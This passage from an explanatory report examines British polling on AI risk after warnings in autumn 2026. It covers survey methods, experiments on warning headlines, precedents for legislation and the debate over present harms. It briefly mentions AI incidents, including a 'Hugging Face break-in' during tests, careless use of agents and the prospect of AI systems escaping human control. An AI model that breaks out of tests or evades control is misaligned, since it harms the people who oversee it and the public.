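Around half of respondents in each of these September polls supported a pause or a slowdown, if Opinium's two groups are combined. Far fewer wanted development to end for good. None of the polls included a question about Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. Someone who chose a temporary pause in Opinium's poll might support that ban or think it too strict.

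Demand for regulation also came before the September warnings, as the YouGov survey in ControlAI's briefings had shown. Opinium surveyed the public for King's College London (2026) on 16–22 April 2026, and ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that two-thirds wanted close regulation even if it slowed development. Opinium's September figure was 69%, but that question did not mention any drawback, so the two results can't show whether support had risen.

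People who want more regulation may have harms other than extinction in mind. When the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the government's statistical agency, asked adults about the negative effects of AI between 3 and 28 June 2026, 81% named difficulty telling whether news or information was fake, 77% the use of personal data without consent, and 63% a greater chance of cybercrime (ONS, 2026). A law on deepfakes or data protection might satisfy many of the people who told Opinium they wanted more rules.

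The answers a survey offers can affect its results, even for a simple question about risks and benefits. A 2023 ONS survey let people say that the two were equal, and 43% did. Only 28% said that the risks were greater, compared with 48% in the King's College London series that October. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* gives a newer ONS figure of 38%. If the ONS kept its wording, that is a larger shift against AI than King's College London found, but the figures don't show whether it came before or after the September warnings.

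### Who answers these polls?

Online pollsters usually survey volunteers, then weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. Weighting cannot fully correct for people who are rarely online. A 2025/26 government survey by DSIT found that 91% of adults used broadband or another home internet connection. The rest are probably harder to reach through an online panel, even if some have smartphones.

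This could make online samples slightly too favourable to AI. CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, from a government tracker survey, found that most people with very low digital familiarity expected AI to have a negative or neutral effect on society. An online poll may also overstate how many people use AI.

Some researchers avoid the problem by using panels of people selected at random. *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes a survey of attitudes to AI and its regulation that the research organisation NatCen conducted with such a panel in November 2024. The survey asked about specific uses in areas such as policing, healthcare and finance because attitudes vary by use. It usefully complements polls about AI in general, but it took place too early to measure the effect of the 2026 warnings.

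### Why a rise after an interview does not prove its effect

If YouGov had asked its question about AI ending human life on 7 September as well as 10 September, and the share calling it realistic had risen by ten points, the two polls still would not show that Hinton's interview caused the rise. Nobody knows how people would have answered on the 10th if he had turned it down.

A lot else happened that week, including Coxon's resignation, Sobel's bill and the letter to Burnham. Amodei published his essay the day before Public First began its poll, and journalists were still reporting on the July incidents. By the time LBC published Opinium's results, King Charles had spoken of the "existential dangers" of AI in the wrong hands and Burnham had discussed AI at the United Nations.

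These events also influenced one another, so even a perfect daily poll could not separate their effects. The interview with Hinton might not have happened without Coxon's resignation, and fewer people might have taken either man seriously without the July incidents.

Comparing viewers with everyone else wouldn't solve the problem either. People who already worry about AI are more likely to watch an interview about its dangers, so viewers would probably be more worried than non-viewers even if the interview had no effect. A pollster could account for starting opinions by questioning the same people before and after the interview, but viewers might also have read more about Coxon or the Hugging Face break-in in the same week.

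The six-country poll gives some reason to doubt that the *Newsnight* interview greatly increased support for a pause in Britain alone. Such an effect might have made Britain stand out, but the highest and lowest results were less than six points apart. The comparison is rough because Britain may have started from a different level of support. It also can't rule out a smaller effect, or an international one, since the clip spread around the world on social media.

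Pollsters also tend to ask about a subject when it is in the news, and they rarely have a recent result from a quieter week for comparison. A poll taken the day after an alarming interview may record a reaction that soon fades. Pollsters would need to repeat the same questions months later to find out whether the September warnings had a lasting effect. Another incident in the meantime would make the later result harder to interpret.

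### Experiments with headlines

An experiment can avoid most of these problems. Researchers divide people at random into groups, show each group something different and ask them all the same questions. Because the people who see the warning are chosen at random, the groups should otherwise be similar, including in how worried they were at the start and what they had seen on the news. A large enough difference between their answers is very likely to come from the warning.

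*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, a 2025 paper in the journal PNAS by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a different analysis after seeing the results. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits.

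Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential risk, whichever headlines they read.

This is better evidence than any of the polls that warnings can change what people think, and some of it comes from Britain. It also makes it more plausible that coverage of the extinction statement contributed to the rise YouGov recorded in 2023. But a television interview with a Nobel laureate may be more persuasive than a headline read in a survey because of who is speaking, or less persuasive because the viewer is distracted. Answers given straight after reading a headline also cannot show whether the effect lasts.

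A new experiment could also find a smaller effect in Britain today, because many participants, including those in the control group, would already have heard about Hinton's 10% estimate. If earlier warnings had already frightened both groups, reading one more would make little difference, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that such warnings do not work.

People who fear AI also don't always support a policy to restrain it. In the American part of the Public First poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk without choosing a pause. In Britain the share was at least 4%, the smallest gap that the six-country ranges allow. Both shares are probably higher, because some people who saw little risk of extinction may have wanted a pause for other reasons.

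Hoes and Gilardi's main results are about concern, so they do not settle whether warnings increase support for regulation. An experiment could test this using Hinton's interview. One group would watch the short clip that *Newsnight* posted, a second his full answer with its caveat, and a third something unrelated. All three would then answer Opinium's questions about regulation and a halt, and again a month later. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the missing caveat mattered. The effect on support for regulation might be small, because 69% of adults already want more regulation and few opponents are left to persuade. A warning might do more to move people from wanting a pause to wanting a complete stop.

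### Have people stopped using AI?

Almost one in four people told Opinium that recent warnings had led them to stop using AI or use it less. The share was about a third among those aged 18 to 34. Priya Minhas of Opinium told LBC that the wider conversation was affecting behaviour as well as attitudes.

YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from October, reported that half of Britons still used AI every week and that their concerns, especially about privacy and trust, did not seem to stop them.

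Both results can be true. LBC reported that the vast majority of Opinium's group had cut down rather than stopped, and someone who goes from using a chatbot daily to using it twice a week is still a weekly user. If four-fifths of the group had only cut down, about 5% of adults would have stopped. Some of them would have been occasional users who were never in YouGov's weekly figure. A fall of a few percentage points in weekly use would be hard to detect without asking the same question before and after.

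There are still good reasons to doubt the size of Opinium's figure. YouGov found in December 2025 that 37% of Britons never used AI. If that was still roughly true in September, almost a quarter of all adults would be more than a third of AI users. It would be remarkable for so many people to change their habits within a few weeks because of news coverage. YouGov also found in December that 34% used AI frequently. "Frequently" and "every week" are not the same, so these figures cannot prove that use had grown by October, but they show no sign of a large fall.

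Many people had also begun to limit their AI use before September. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), published on 10 July, reported that 42% were deliberately doing so. The most common reasons were privacy, security and compliance with rules (29%), followed by a preference for familiar ways of working (22%). Someone who had cut down in the spring to protect their data could easily have told Opinium in September that the warnings were the reason, particularly if the question suggested it.

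People are also not very good at reporting how often they do things, or why. They may tell a pollster that they use AI less to show that they disapprove of it. Company records of how often British users logged in before and after 9 September would be more reliable, though researchers would have to allow for the end of the school holidays, when pupils and students start using chatbots again.

The higher figure among young adults is more plausible than it may seem. According to To Thema Online, Generation Z, broadly people in their teens and twenties, uses AI more often than older generations but is also more likely to limit its use deliberately and to think the risks outweigh the benefits. Frequent users also have more use to cut back.

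Many people also use AI while disliking the companies that make it. In the YouGov results that TechRadar reported on 2 October, 59% of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, as did 52% of people who used AI weekly. Only daily users were more positive than negative, by 41% to 34%. Of those who had given up AI, 69% had an unfavourable opinion. They may have stopped because they disliked the companies, or they may have found the products disappointing. Some people who dislike AI may keep using it because their job requires it or because companies have built it into other products. In the King's College London study, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

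## When does public concern become law in Britain?

In an Opinium poll in September 2026, 69% of British adults wanted more regulation of AI, yet by the end of November the government had not promised a law on frontier models. Governments often don't act on majority opinion. A poll like Opinium's shows what people think about an issue but gives little indication of how much it matters to them, which an MP worried about the next election needs to know.

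### Opinion and salience

In a hypothetical constituency, 40,000 people vote and the MP has a majority of 4,000. If 70% of the voters want an AI law, 28,000 of them disagree with an MP who opposes it. But if only 1% would stop voting for the MP over the issue, the MP risks losing 400 votes. The MP could lose the seat over a hospital closure that drives away 10%, or 4,000 votes, even if most voters have no view on it.

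Ministers also have limited time, so every year they can put off a bill that most people would welcome in favour of one that more people are demanding.

Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem or issue facing the country. The answers reflect both how much people care about a subject and how badly they think it is going. Someone who has always cared about defence may mention it only when a war looks possible.

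Public priorities and government plans sometimes match closely. *Immigration Concern hits three-year high* (Jordan, 2013) reported that concern about immigration had reached its highest level since June 2010 on the day the Queen's Speech announced an immigration bill. Ministers can't have written the bill in response to that poll, because they plan the speech well in advance. They may have been responding to the earlier rise in concern, or their own talk about immigration may have contributed to it.

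### What the Queen's Speech reveals

Jennings and John (2009), in *The Dynamics of Political Attention*, looked for a pattern over a much longer period. They compared answers to Gallup's "most important problem" question with the topics in each Queen's Speech from 1960 to 2001. They used an error-correction model, which assumes that public concern and government attention have a normal long-run relationship and tend to return to it. In simplified form:

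ΔA = a × ΔC − b × (A₋₁ − k × C₋₁)

A is the government's attention to a topic, C is public concern about it, Δ is the change since the previous year, and ₋₁ marks the previous year's value. The number a measures the immediate response, k sets the long-run relationship, and b is the share of the gap that closes each year.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a is 0.1, b is 0.5 and k is 0.5. If concern about housing rises from 20% to 40% and stays there, housing's share of the speech should rise from 10% to 12% in the first year, then to 16%, then 18%, and eventually to 20%. A government can therefore respond to the public but take years to do so fully.

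Jennings and John found both immediate and long-run responses for the economy, health and employment. They found only a long-run response for education, law and order, housing and defence. They do not report either response for technology.

The study measures attention, so it does not show whether ministers did what voters wanted. A speech that promises to relax a rule counts as attention just as much as one that promises to tighten it. A recession could also raise both public concern and government activity, without either causing the other. Speeches also announce plans, which governments do not always carry out. The 2024 King's Speech mentioned legislation for the most powerful AI models, but none appeared.

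*Party Mandates and the Politics of Attention* (Froio, Bevan and Jennings, 2016) counted Acts of Parliament on 17 topics from 1983 to 2008 and compared them with public priorities, party manifestos and the front pages of The Times. In its fullest model, each extra unit of public attention to a topic was associated with 0.028 more Acts in the next session. If the unit is a percentage point, a ten-point rise in the share of people naming an issue would correspond to about 0.3 more Acts. About half of any change carries over from one session to the next, so if the higher concern lasted, the effect would grow to nearly 0.6 of an Act per session.

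That is a modest effect, but Froio and colleagues found it more consistently than the effect of manifestos. In a separate analysis of whole parliaments, roughly every 27 statements about a topic in the winning party's manifesto produced one more Act. Labour's 2024 pledge on powerful AI models took up part of one sentence. The ratio is an average across many subjects and can't predict what happens to any one promise, but it is consistent with what happened to a pledge that had few defenders in government.

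The study found that newspaper coverage had no separate effect on legislation. This is a reason not to assume that a widely reported interview changes legislation by itself, although the study measured only Wednesday front pages, and coverage could still influence laws by first changing what the public worries about. The analysis of public priorities had to exclude science because respondents consistently failed to name it as an important issue. The study period ended long before ChatGPT, so the study can't show how Parliament responds when a technology becomes a public priority.

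### Two accounts of attention and policy

The American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why some concerns lead to action and others don't. In his account, problems, policies and politics develop separately, like three streams. People must see a condition as a problem, somebody must have a workable proposal, and the political mood must favour action. Occasionally an event or a change of leadership opens a "policy window", in which all three can come together. Kingdon thought that bringing them together often required a policy entrepreneur, someone inside or outside government who attaches a ready solution to a current problem.

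In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle that begins when experts know about a problem but the public mostly ignores it. A dramatic event then alarms people and makes them hope for a quick solution. They lose interest as they learn how much the solution would cost and who would have to give something up, and their attention moves to another issue.

*Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, by Carter and Childs, describes a reply to Downs by the political scientists Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood. They argued that governments often create new institutions and programmes at the peak of public alarm. These can keep working after the public has lost interest. AISI fits this description, since it began in the year of the extinction statement and survived two changes of prime minister.

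The two accounts are compatible. A campaigner who believed both would have a bill ready before the public became alarmed and try to pass it before people began to weigh its drawbacks.

### The Climate Change Act 2008

Two staff members at the environmental group Friends of the Earth, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, had the idea for the Climate Change Act in late 2004. Britain's emissions had stopped falling, and Worthington was frustrated by targets so distant that ministers could miss them without consequence. Williams wrote a two-page draft bill that would require annual cuts in carbon dioxide. Three MPs from different parties introduced it on 7 April 2005, but a general election was a month away and the bill went no further.

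The Big Ask campaign began on 25 May 2005 with the singer Thom Yorke. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, rejected the need for a law. Ministers had reasons to be careful, because business had fought a levy on energy use in 1999 and fuel price protests had nearly brought the country to a standstill in 2000.

Friends of the Earth concentrated on persuading MPs through their constituents. It asked MPs to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that rarely leads to a debate. About 200 postcards from constituents seemed to be enough to get an MP to sign. ControlAI's email campaign produced at most about 15 messages per MP.

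Competition between the parties made the decisive difference. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005 and used the environment to improve his party's image. On 1 September 2006 he joined Friends of the Earth in calling for a climate bill, and the Liberal Democrats supported one the same day. David Miliband, who had replaced Beckett, said privately that Labour "cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea", according to Carter and Childs. By 12 October, 412 of 646 MPs had signed, and Miliband indicated that the government would legislate. The formal announcement came in the Queen's Speech on 15 November, according to Friends of the Earth's *The Big Ask*, which also gives the earlier dates.

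The signatures helped, but signing an early day motion commits an MP to very little, as lgonza notes. Cameron's decision made it politically damaging for the government to refuse. Carter and Childs also point to stronger climate science, rising public concern and the Stern review of the economics of climate change, which appeared on 30 October. They credit Friends of the Earth with bringing politicians a solution at the right moment. Childs worked on the campaign, so he had an interest in that conclusion, but Miliband also publicly acknowledged the group's role.

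Parliament spent another two years on the details. On the advice of the new Committee on Climate Change, ministers raised the 2050 target from a 60% cut in emissions to 80%. They refused to make annual targets binding, although Friends of the Earth says the final bill met all of its major demands. MPs approved the bill on 28 October 2008 by 463 votes to three, and it received Royal Assent on 26 November, three and a half years after the campaign began.

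The bill also avoided the stage in Downs's cycle when people see what they will have to pay. It set targets without specifying how to meet them, and the campaign deliberately did not oppose nuclear power. Those in Britain who stood to lose most from the bill were already weak. Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother (2023) argue that Britain could not have adopted strong climate policy so soon without the earlier decline of its coal industry.

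Carter and Jacobs, in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, conclude from this period that policy windows can stay open for much longer than a moment of alarm. These windows can still close. In interviews for Green Alliance's *Building a political mandate for climate action* (2021), 23 current and former MPs said they felt very little pressure to act on climate change. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which their former leader had demanded, and The Climate Coalition's *Defend the Climate Change Act* asks people to write to their MPs in support of it.

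### The firearms laws of 1997

On 13 March 1996 a man with legally owned handguns killed 16 children and their teacher at a primary school in Dunblane, Scotland. Bereaved families and local people called for a ban on handguns, and the Snowdrop petition collected about 700,000 signatures within months.

The government asked a judge, Lord Cullen, to hold an inquiry. Shooting organisations opposed a handgun ban. So did the Conservative majority on the Commons Home Affairs Committee, which argued that a ban would punish law-abiding owners. Cullen reported on 16 October. He preferred that owners keep their guns partly dismantled. If that proved impractical, he suggested banning private ownership of most handguns. John Major's Conservative government immediately went further and proposed to ban all handguns except small-calibre ones kept at secure clubs.

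The resulting Act received Royal Assent on 27 February 1997, less than a year after the shooting. Labour, which had supported a complete ban, won the election that May and banned the remaining small-calibre pistols in a second Act on 27 November.

Parliament acted unusually quickly for several reasons. The harm was clear and the remedy was easy to understand. The Firearms Act 1968 already listed prohibited weapons, so Parliament could amend it, and ministers did not need to create a regulator or write a new definition of danger. An election was approaching, and neither main party wanted to seem indifferent to the deaths. The people who lost their guns were angry but few, and the state compensated them.

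Parliament had passed a narrower law after an earlier shooting. When a gunman killed 16 people in Hungerford in 1987, it banned most semi-automatic rifles but left handguns legal, even though he had also used a handgun. A focusing event can therefore lead quickly to a law that doesn't fix a closely related weakness exposed by the same event.

### The Online Safety Act 2023

Several things led to the Online Safety Act. The government published its first proposals on internet safety in October 2017. The following month, 14-year-old Molly Russell died after seeing a lot of material about self-harm and suicide online. Her father spoke publicly about her death in January 2019, which greatly increased the pressure on ministers. That April, the government proposed a legal duty of care for online platforms in a white paper. Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant,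 had already developed this idea for the Carnegie UK Trust.

The law was slow to write even after ministers had a proposal. They published a draft bill in May 2021, a joint committee of MPs and peers recommended extensive changes that December, and the full bill reached the Commons in March 2022. Supporters of free speech objected to duties covering material that was legal but harmful to adults, and ministers removed those duties that November. Messaging companies opposed a power they thought could force them to weaken encryption, and WhatsApp and Signal suggested they might leave Britain rather than comply. The power stayed in the bill, but ministers said they would not use it until suitable technology existed.

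Public pressure made the Online Safety Bill stricter. In September 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to Molly Russell's death. In January 2023 ministers agreed to make some senior managers criminally liable after dozens of Conservative MPs threatened to rebel. The bill received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023, four and a half years after the white paper and under the fourth prime minister to work on it. The main duties on platforms began to apply in 2025.

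Because of the delay, ministers later had to work out how a law written mainly for social media and search engines applied to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which appeared eight months after they introduced the bill.

| Law | Trigger | Ready proposal | Main opposition | Time to Royal Assent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Act 2008 | Campaign and competition between parties | Two-page bill with annual targets | Ministers who feared the cost, at first | 3½ years from the campaign's launch |
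| Firearms laws of 1997 | Dunblane shooting | Additions to an existing list of banned weapons | Gun owners and some Conservative MPs | 11 months for the first Act, 20 for the second |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Years of pressure over harm to children | Duty of care for platforms | Free-speech advocates and technology companies | 4½ years from the white paper |

### Where AI ranks

In YouGov's *From the following list, which do you consider to be the biggest* (2026), published in October, respondents had to choose the biggest threat to the UK. This kind of question reveals more about priorities than asking whether people are concerned about AI, because respondents can't choose every threat. But it is an imperfect guide to how they would vote. Someone might think a hostile state is the biggest threat to the country but care most about food prices at the next election.

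A general issue tracker is closer to what a party strategist wants. In Ipsos's November 2026 poll of more than 1,000 adults, inflation and immigration were joint first at 37%, followed by the economy at 31%, while 18% named defence. Fakti.bg's *Inflation equals immigration as the leading concern in the UK* reports these figures and does not mention AI. AI was evidently not close to first place, but its absence from a short news report doesn't prove that very few people named it. The report also omits health, which is usually one of the public's main concerns.

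The percentages also show how strongly other issues compete with AI for public concern. Concern about inflation rose by seven points in a single month, and by 16 points among Labour voters, whose support Burnham most needs to keep. His remark that the growth in AI's salience had been "unbelievable" could be correct even if AI still ranks far below the cost of living.

If AI reached defence's 18% and stayed there, the estimates by Froio and colleagues would imply about half an extra Act in the next session and one extra Act per session in the long run. This is a rough extrapolation from older subjects, and it does not predict what the Act would contain.

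### Is a law ready, and who would pay for it?

By the end of November 2026, Parliament had Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, an amendment for emergency shutdowns and a committee's plan for a new AI regulator. Ministers could use these proposals if a crisis comes. But the proposals differ about what the law should do, whereas Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign gave every MP the same simple request. Sobel's bill is also a private member's bill, and Friends of the Earth had learned from earlier campaigns to seek a government bill because private member's bills had achieved less.

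The most obvious cost of AI regulation would fall on a few companies, most of them American. They have few votes in Britain but far better access to ministers than gun owners had in 1996, and they can offer or withhold investment. Campaigners are in a weaker position in this respect than climate campaigners were, because coal was in decline when Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, while successive governments have tried to attract the AI industry.

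Businesses sometimes ask for regulation. In July 2005 a group of energy companies joined environmental organisations in asking for annual emissions targets, because predictable rules would help the companies plan investment. Some heads of AI companies have also called for legislation, but their support may depend on what it requires. A rule requiring tests they already carry out would burden them much less than one letting a regulator cancel a release.

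A strict law might also inconvenience ordinary users. About half of Britons use AI every week, and they might object if a regulator kept a new model out of Britain while colleagues abroad could use it. Most people have had no reason to think about this so far. Downs's theory suggests that support for a strict law could fall once they do, so polls taken before anyone proposes a specific restriction may overstate how much support it would keep.

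### Reaching companies abroad

Parliament can pass a law about conduct anywhere in the world. Making a foreign company obey it is much harder, because British officials can't enter an office in California or seize its computers, and American courts generally don't collect other countries' regulatory fines.

The dispute over Clearview AI shows that even the first step, establishing whether British law applies, can take more than three years. The American company built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. The Information Commissioner's Office fined it more than £7.5 million in May 2022 for breaking data protection law. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023, ruling that the regulator had no jurisdiction because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back.

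The Online Safety Act was designed to reach foreign companies with British users. Ofcom can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and ask a court to block a service. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to provide information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in the United States, refused to pay.

Frontier AI companies would find it harder to ignore a British regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and customers in Britain, so a court could affect their staff, contracts and income there. A regulator could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, and the government could refuse to buy from a company that did not comply.

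A larger fine does not always give a company more reason to comply. If a developer had annual revenue of £50 billion, including £1.5 billion from Britain, a fine of 10% of worldwide revenue would be £5 billion, more than three years of its British revenue. A company that expected to pay such a fine might leave Britain, as the messaging companies threatened to do. A smaller fine that it would stay and pay could influence it more.

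Control over the British market also does little about dangers that arise in tests abroad, as the Hugging Face break-in did, or about models whose weights anyone can download. None of the three earlier laws faces quite the same difficulty. The firearms laws deal with objects that people keep in Britain. The Climate Change Act places its main duties on British ministers. The Online Safety Act often applies to foreign companies, but usually for services that people use in Britain. A law to prevent the loss of control of AI would have to influence how companies build and test systems before anyone in Britain uses them.

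### Where the comparisons fail

*Carbon emissions regulation in the UK* (Diski and Collington, 2024) is a case study for an Ada Lovelace Institute project on lessons for AI regulation. Scientists warned of future global harm from both climate change and AI, and Britain could cause or prevent only a small part of either. But each tonne of carbon dioxide that Britain avoids slightly reduces warming, even if other countries do nothing. With AI, one careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so making British developers safer could have almost no effect on the total risk. A British law would then matter mainly as an example, or as something to offer in international talks.

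Scientists could also measure emissions and temperatures when MPs debated the Climate Change Act, so ministers could put a number in the law and have an independent committee check whether the country was meeting it. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how close an AI system is to escaping human control, which makes it hard to set a legal target or to know when a developer has met it.

Dunblane is a poor model for a different reason. Parliament could act after the deaths to prevent similar ones, but it could not act after human extinction. Any focusing event that leads to an AI law will therefore have to be smaller, and the law might address only that event, as the rifle ban did after Hungerford.

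All three cases ended in an Act, so they also leave out campaigns that failed. In Hungary, more than 400 civil society groups supported a draft climate law based partly on British experience, but the government withdrew it shortly before the 2010 election amid opposition from fossil fuel companies. Labour's AI pledge shows that a manifesto promise may not be enough to produce a law in Britain.

Time is the largest difference between AI and online safety. If ministers published a white paper on frontier AI in January 2027 and took as long as they did over the Online Safety Act, the law would receive Royal Assent in the summer of 2031, and Coxon's warning was about the end of this decade. A law could be in place before the end of 2027 if it moved as fast as the first firearms Act, but that Act only had to extend the list of banned guns.

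## Do the warnings crowd out present harms or serve AI companies?

Parliament has time for only a few technology bills in each session, so people who want it to deal with present harms from biased or unsafe AI systems have reason to worry when politicians talk about extinction instead. Other critics suspect that AI companies profit from the warnings, which could help them sell their products. Either objection could be right even if the other is wrong.

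### The 2023 letter to Sunak

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 civil society organisations told Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the event was "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, according to its *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). The signatories listed by Ekklesia included American, European and international union confederations representing tens of millions of workers.

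UNI Global Union reported that the signatories called the summit a "closed-door event" too focused on "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI. They added that the companies building those systems now wanted to shape the rules. Kate Bell of the TUC said that AI was already making "life-changing decisions" about how people work and who gets fired.

As the summit opened, the freedom of expression organisation ARTICLE 19 made a more specific demand in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*. It wanted the government to stop using mass surveillance systems and remove those already in place. Such harms had already occurred in Britain. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, and that month the Home Office dropped a visa-sorting algorithm that used applicants' nationality.

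Sunak kept the summit's focus on frontier AI, but its programme was broader than the letter implied. One discussion on the first day covered election disruption, bias, crime and inequality. The guests included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the US-based AI Now Institute, and the Bletchley Declaration mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, came close to the signatories' position in a speech in London on the summit's first day. She suggested that losing his health cover because of a faulty algorithm would be existential for an old man.

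### Where the money and the laws went

The warnings crowded out present harms only if those harms would otherwise have received more money or attention. The best evidence that this happened is government spending. The government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became AISI, while in February 2024 it offered existing regulators £10 million to build AI expertise. Two years later, regulators were still short of funds. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, at least 13 regulators had responsibilities for AI, but none was dedicated to it.

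But without the warnings, the £100 million would probably have gone to computing infrastructure and public services, as ministers first planned, rather than to the regulators who deal with privacy and discrimination. AISI did drop bias as a subject when the government renamed it in 2025, but a wish to please the US government explains this better than fear of extinction.

The legislative record suggests that the extinction warnings have not crowded out present harms. Parliament has legislated on deepfakes and image generators but not on the control of frontier models.

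Automated decisions are a more awkward case, because Parliament loosened the rules on them. Before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation could let a computer alone make an important decision about someone only in limited circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. The Act allows such decisions much more widely, although people must be able to challenge them and ask for a human to intervene. It keeps tighter limits where a decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records. This change affects far more people than a ban on superintelligence would, yet it attracted much less attention. If another AI issue crowded it out, it was copyright, which the two Houses were arguing about at the time.

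Headlines about AI catastrophe did not make people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worry less about immediate harms, which suggests that public concern is not a fixed quantity. But the experiments studied readers, not government spending, and a minister who spends more of a budget on one purpose has less for another.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes a different criticism, that talk of extinction has not produced sustained public mobilisation. It gives several psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find little in stories about extinction that connects with their own lives. Interest in the subject grew quickly in autumn 2026, after the paper came out, but one autumn of greater interest does not amount to sustained mobilisation. If the paper is right, even campaigners who care only about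 extinction would do well to talk about concrete harms.

### The human rights committee's inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry into AI on 25 July 2025, more than a year before Coxon resigned. Privacy Laws & Business' *News in Brief* lists the inquiry's subjects as privacy, discrimination and how people can obtain a remedy when AI violates their rights. Written submissions closed in September 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. Lord Alton of Liverpool chaired the hearings that followed, and Sobel was then an ordinary member.

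Most of the witnesses worked on present harms. *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), the transcript of one Joint Committee on Human Rights session on 29 October, lists Amnesty International UK, Privacy International, Big Brother Watch and Glitch, a charity that campaigns against online abuse. Committee members later questioned Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. They also heard from Google, Microsoft and Meta, and finished with Narayan.

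In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness objected that the AI bill Labour had promised would neglect present harms. The witness said the government had described the bill as being about "tomorrow's models, not today's", and that it would probably be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. The witness also complained that ministers had no plan for the current risks set out in the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, who himself warns of extinction, had supplied evidence for this objection through that report.

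The committee published its own report on 14 September 2026. It called for a wide-ranging AI bill, a single regulator and some outright prohibitions.

A single regulator could take the whole complaint of someone who suspects that software unfairly rejected their job application. At present, the Information Commissioner's Office handles complaints about personal data and the equality commission handles those about discrimination. The applicant may not know which kind of complaint they have, because only the employer and its supplier can see how the software works. But a single regulator would also need to understand banking, policing and medicine, and the regulators who appeared in February had warned that legal powers alone would not be enough. It would be no improvement if it had to do the work of 13 regulators on the budget of one.

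Prohibitions leave a regulator less to weigh up. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans social scoring and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. A company knows in advance that it cannot offer such a product, however useful a customer might find it. The difficulty is in the definitions and exceptions. The Act also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places but allows it in certain serious cases, so the restriction's effect depends largely on how broadly governments interpret those cases.

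The committee's report came out six days after Coxon's resignation and two days after Amodei called for slower development. LBC's article about it also covered Musk's and Altman's support for Amodei, so the committee shared the coverage with people whose warnings are said to crowd out its subject. Without those warnings, though, editors might have been less interested in a report on AI.

### One bill or two?

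People worried about discrimination and those worried about extinction both want Parliament to pass a law, and some of the same powers would help both. If a public body could demand access to a model, it could test whether the model ranks female job applicants lower and whether it helps people make biological weapons. A duty to report serious incidents would also help with both.

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a survey of 11 countries from spring 2024. More than four in five people in the UK wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, compared with around 60% in Italy and South Korea. Across the survey, demand for strict rules on AI at work was highest when respondents heard that AI would eliminate jobs without making firms more profitable, and fell sharply when they heard that it would also create jobs.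 Many supporters of regulation evidently care about who gains and who loses from AI, and a law that dealt only with superintelligence would give them little of what they want.

The two groups do compete over what should go into a bill. A law on frontier models would place duties on a few companies. The broader bill that the human rights committee wants could also affect employers, banks, police forces and government departments, all of which might ask for exemptions. Kyle's plan for a larger AI bill in 2025 had already shown that adding subjects to a bill can delay it. Anyone who expects a catastrophe by 2030 therefore has good reason to prefer a short bill now, but that bill would not help someone who has just lost their benefits because of a faulty algorithm.

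Parliament could pass a short law on frontier models first and deal with everything else later. The human rights groups would then have to trust ministers to deal with the rest, and the fate of Labour's 2024 pledge gives them little reason to. They might do better to insist that a frontier bill include at least a few protections that would take little parliamentary time, such as a right to an explanation of an automated decision.

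### Mistral's accusation

The commercial objection grew louder in September 2026, when Mistral, a French AI developer, told the news agency AFP in a statement that some companies were using the moment to strengthen their market position by promoting rules that favoured them over competitors. Estado de Minas' *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição'* (2026) quotes Mistral as referring only to "some actors", but the French technology site Clubic took these to be OpenAI and Anthropic.

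Mistral accepted that models become powerful when people give them tools and freedom to act, and that careless use of AI agents had already had serious consequences. It proposed suitable computing infrastructure, proper supervision and strict limits on what each system can access. At the end of the month its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC that the American safety debate had been a cover for rivals' "negligence", as Constantin (2026) reported in *'A cover for the negligence'*. He said Mistral would not slow down.

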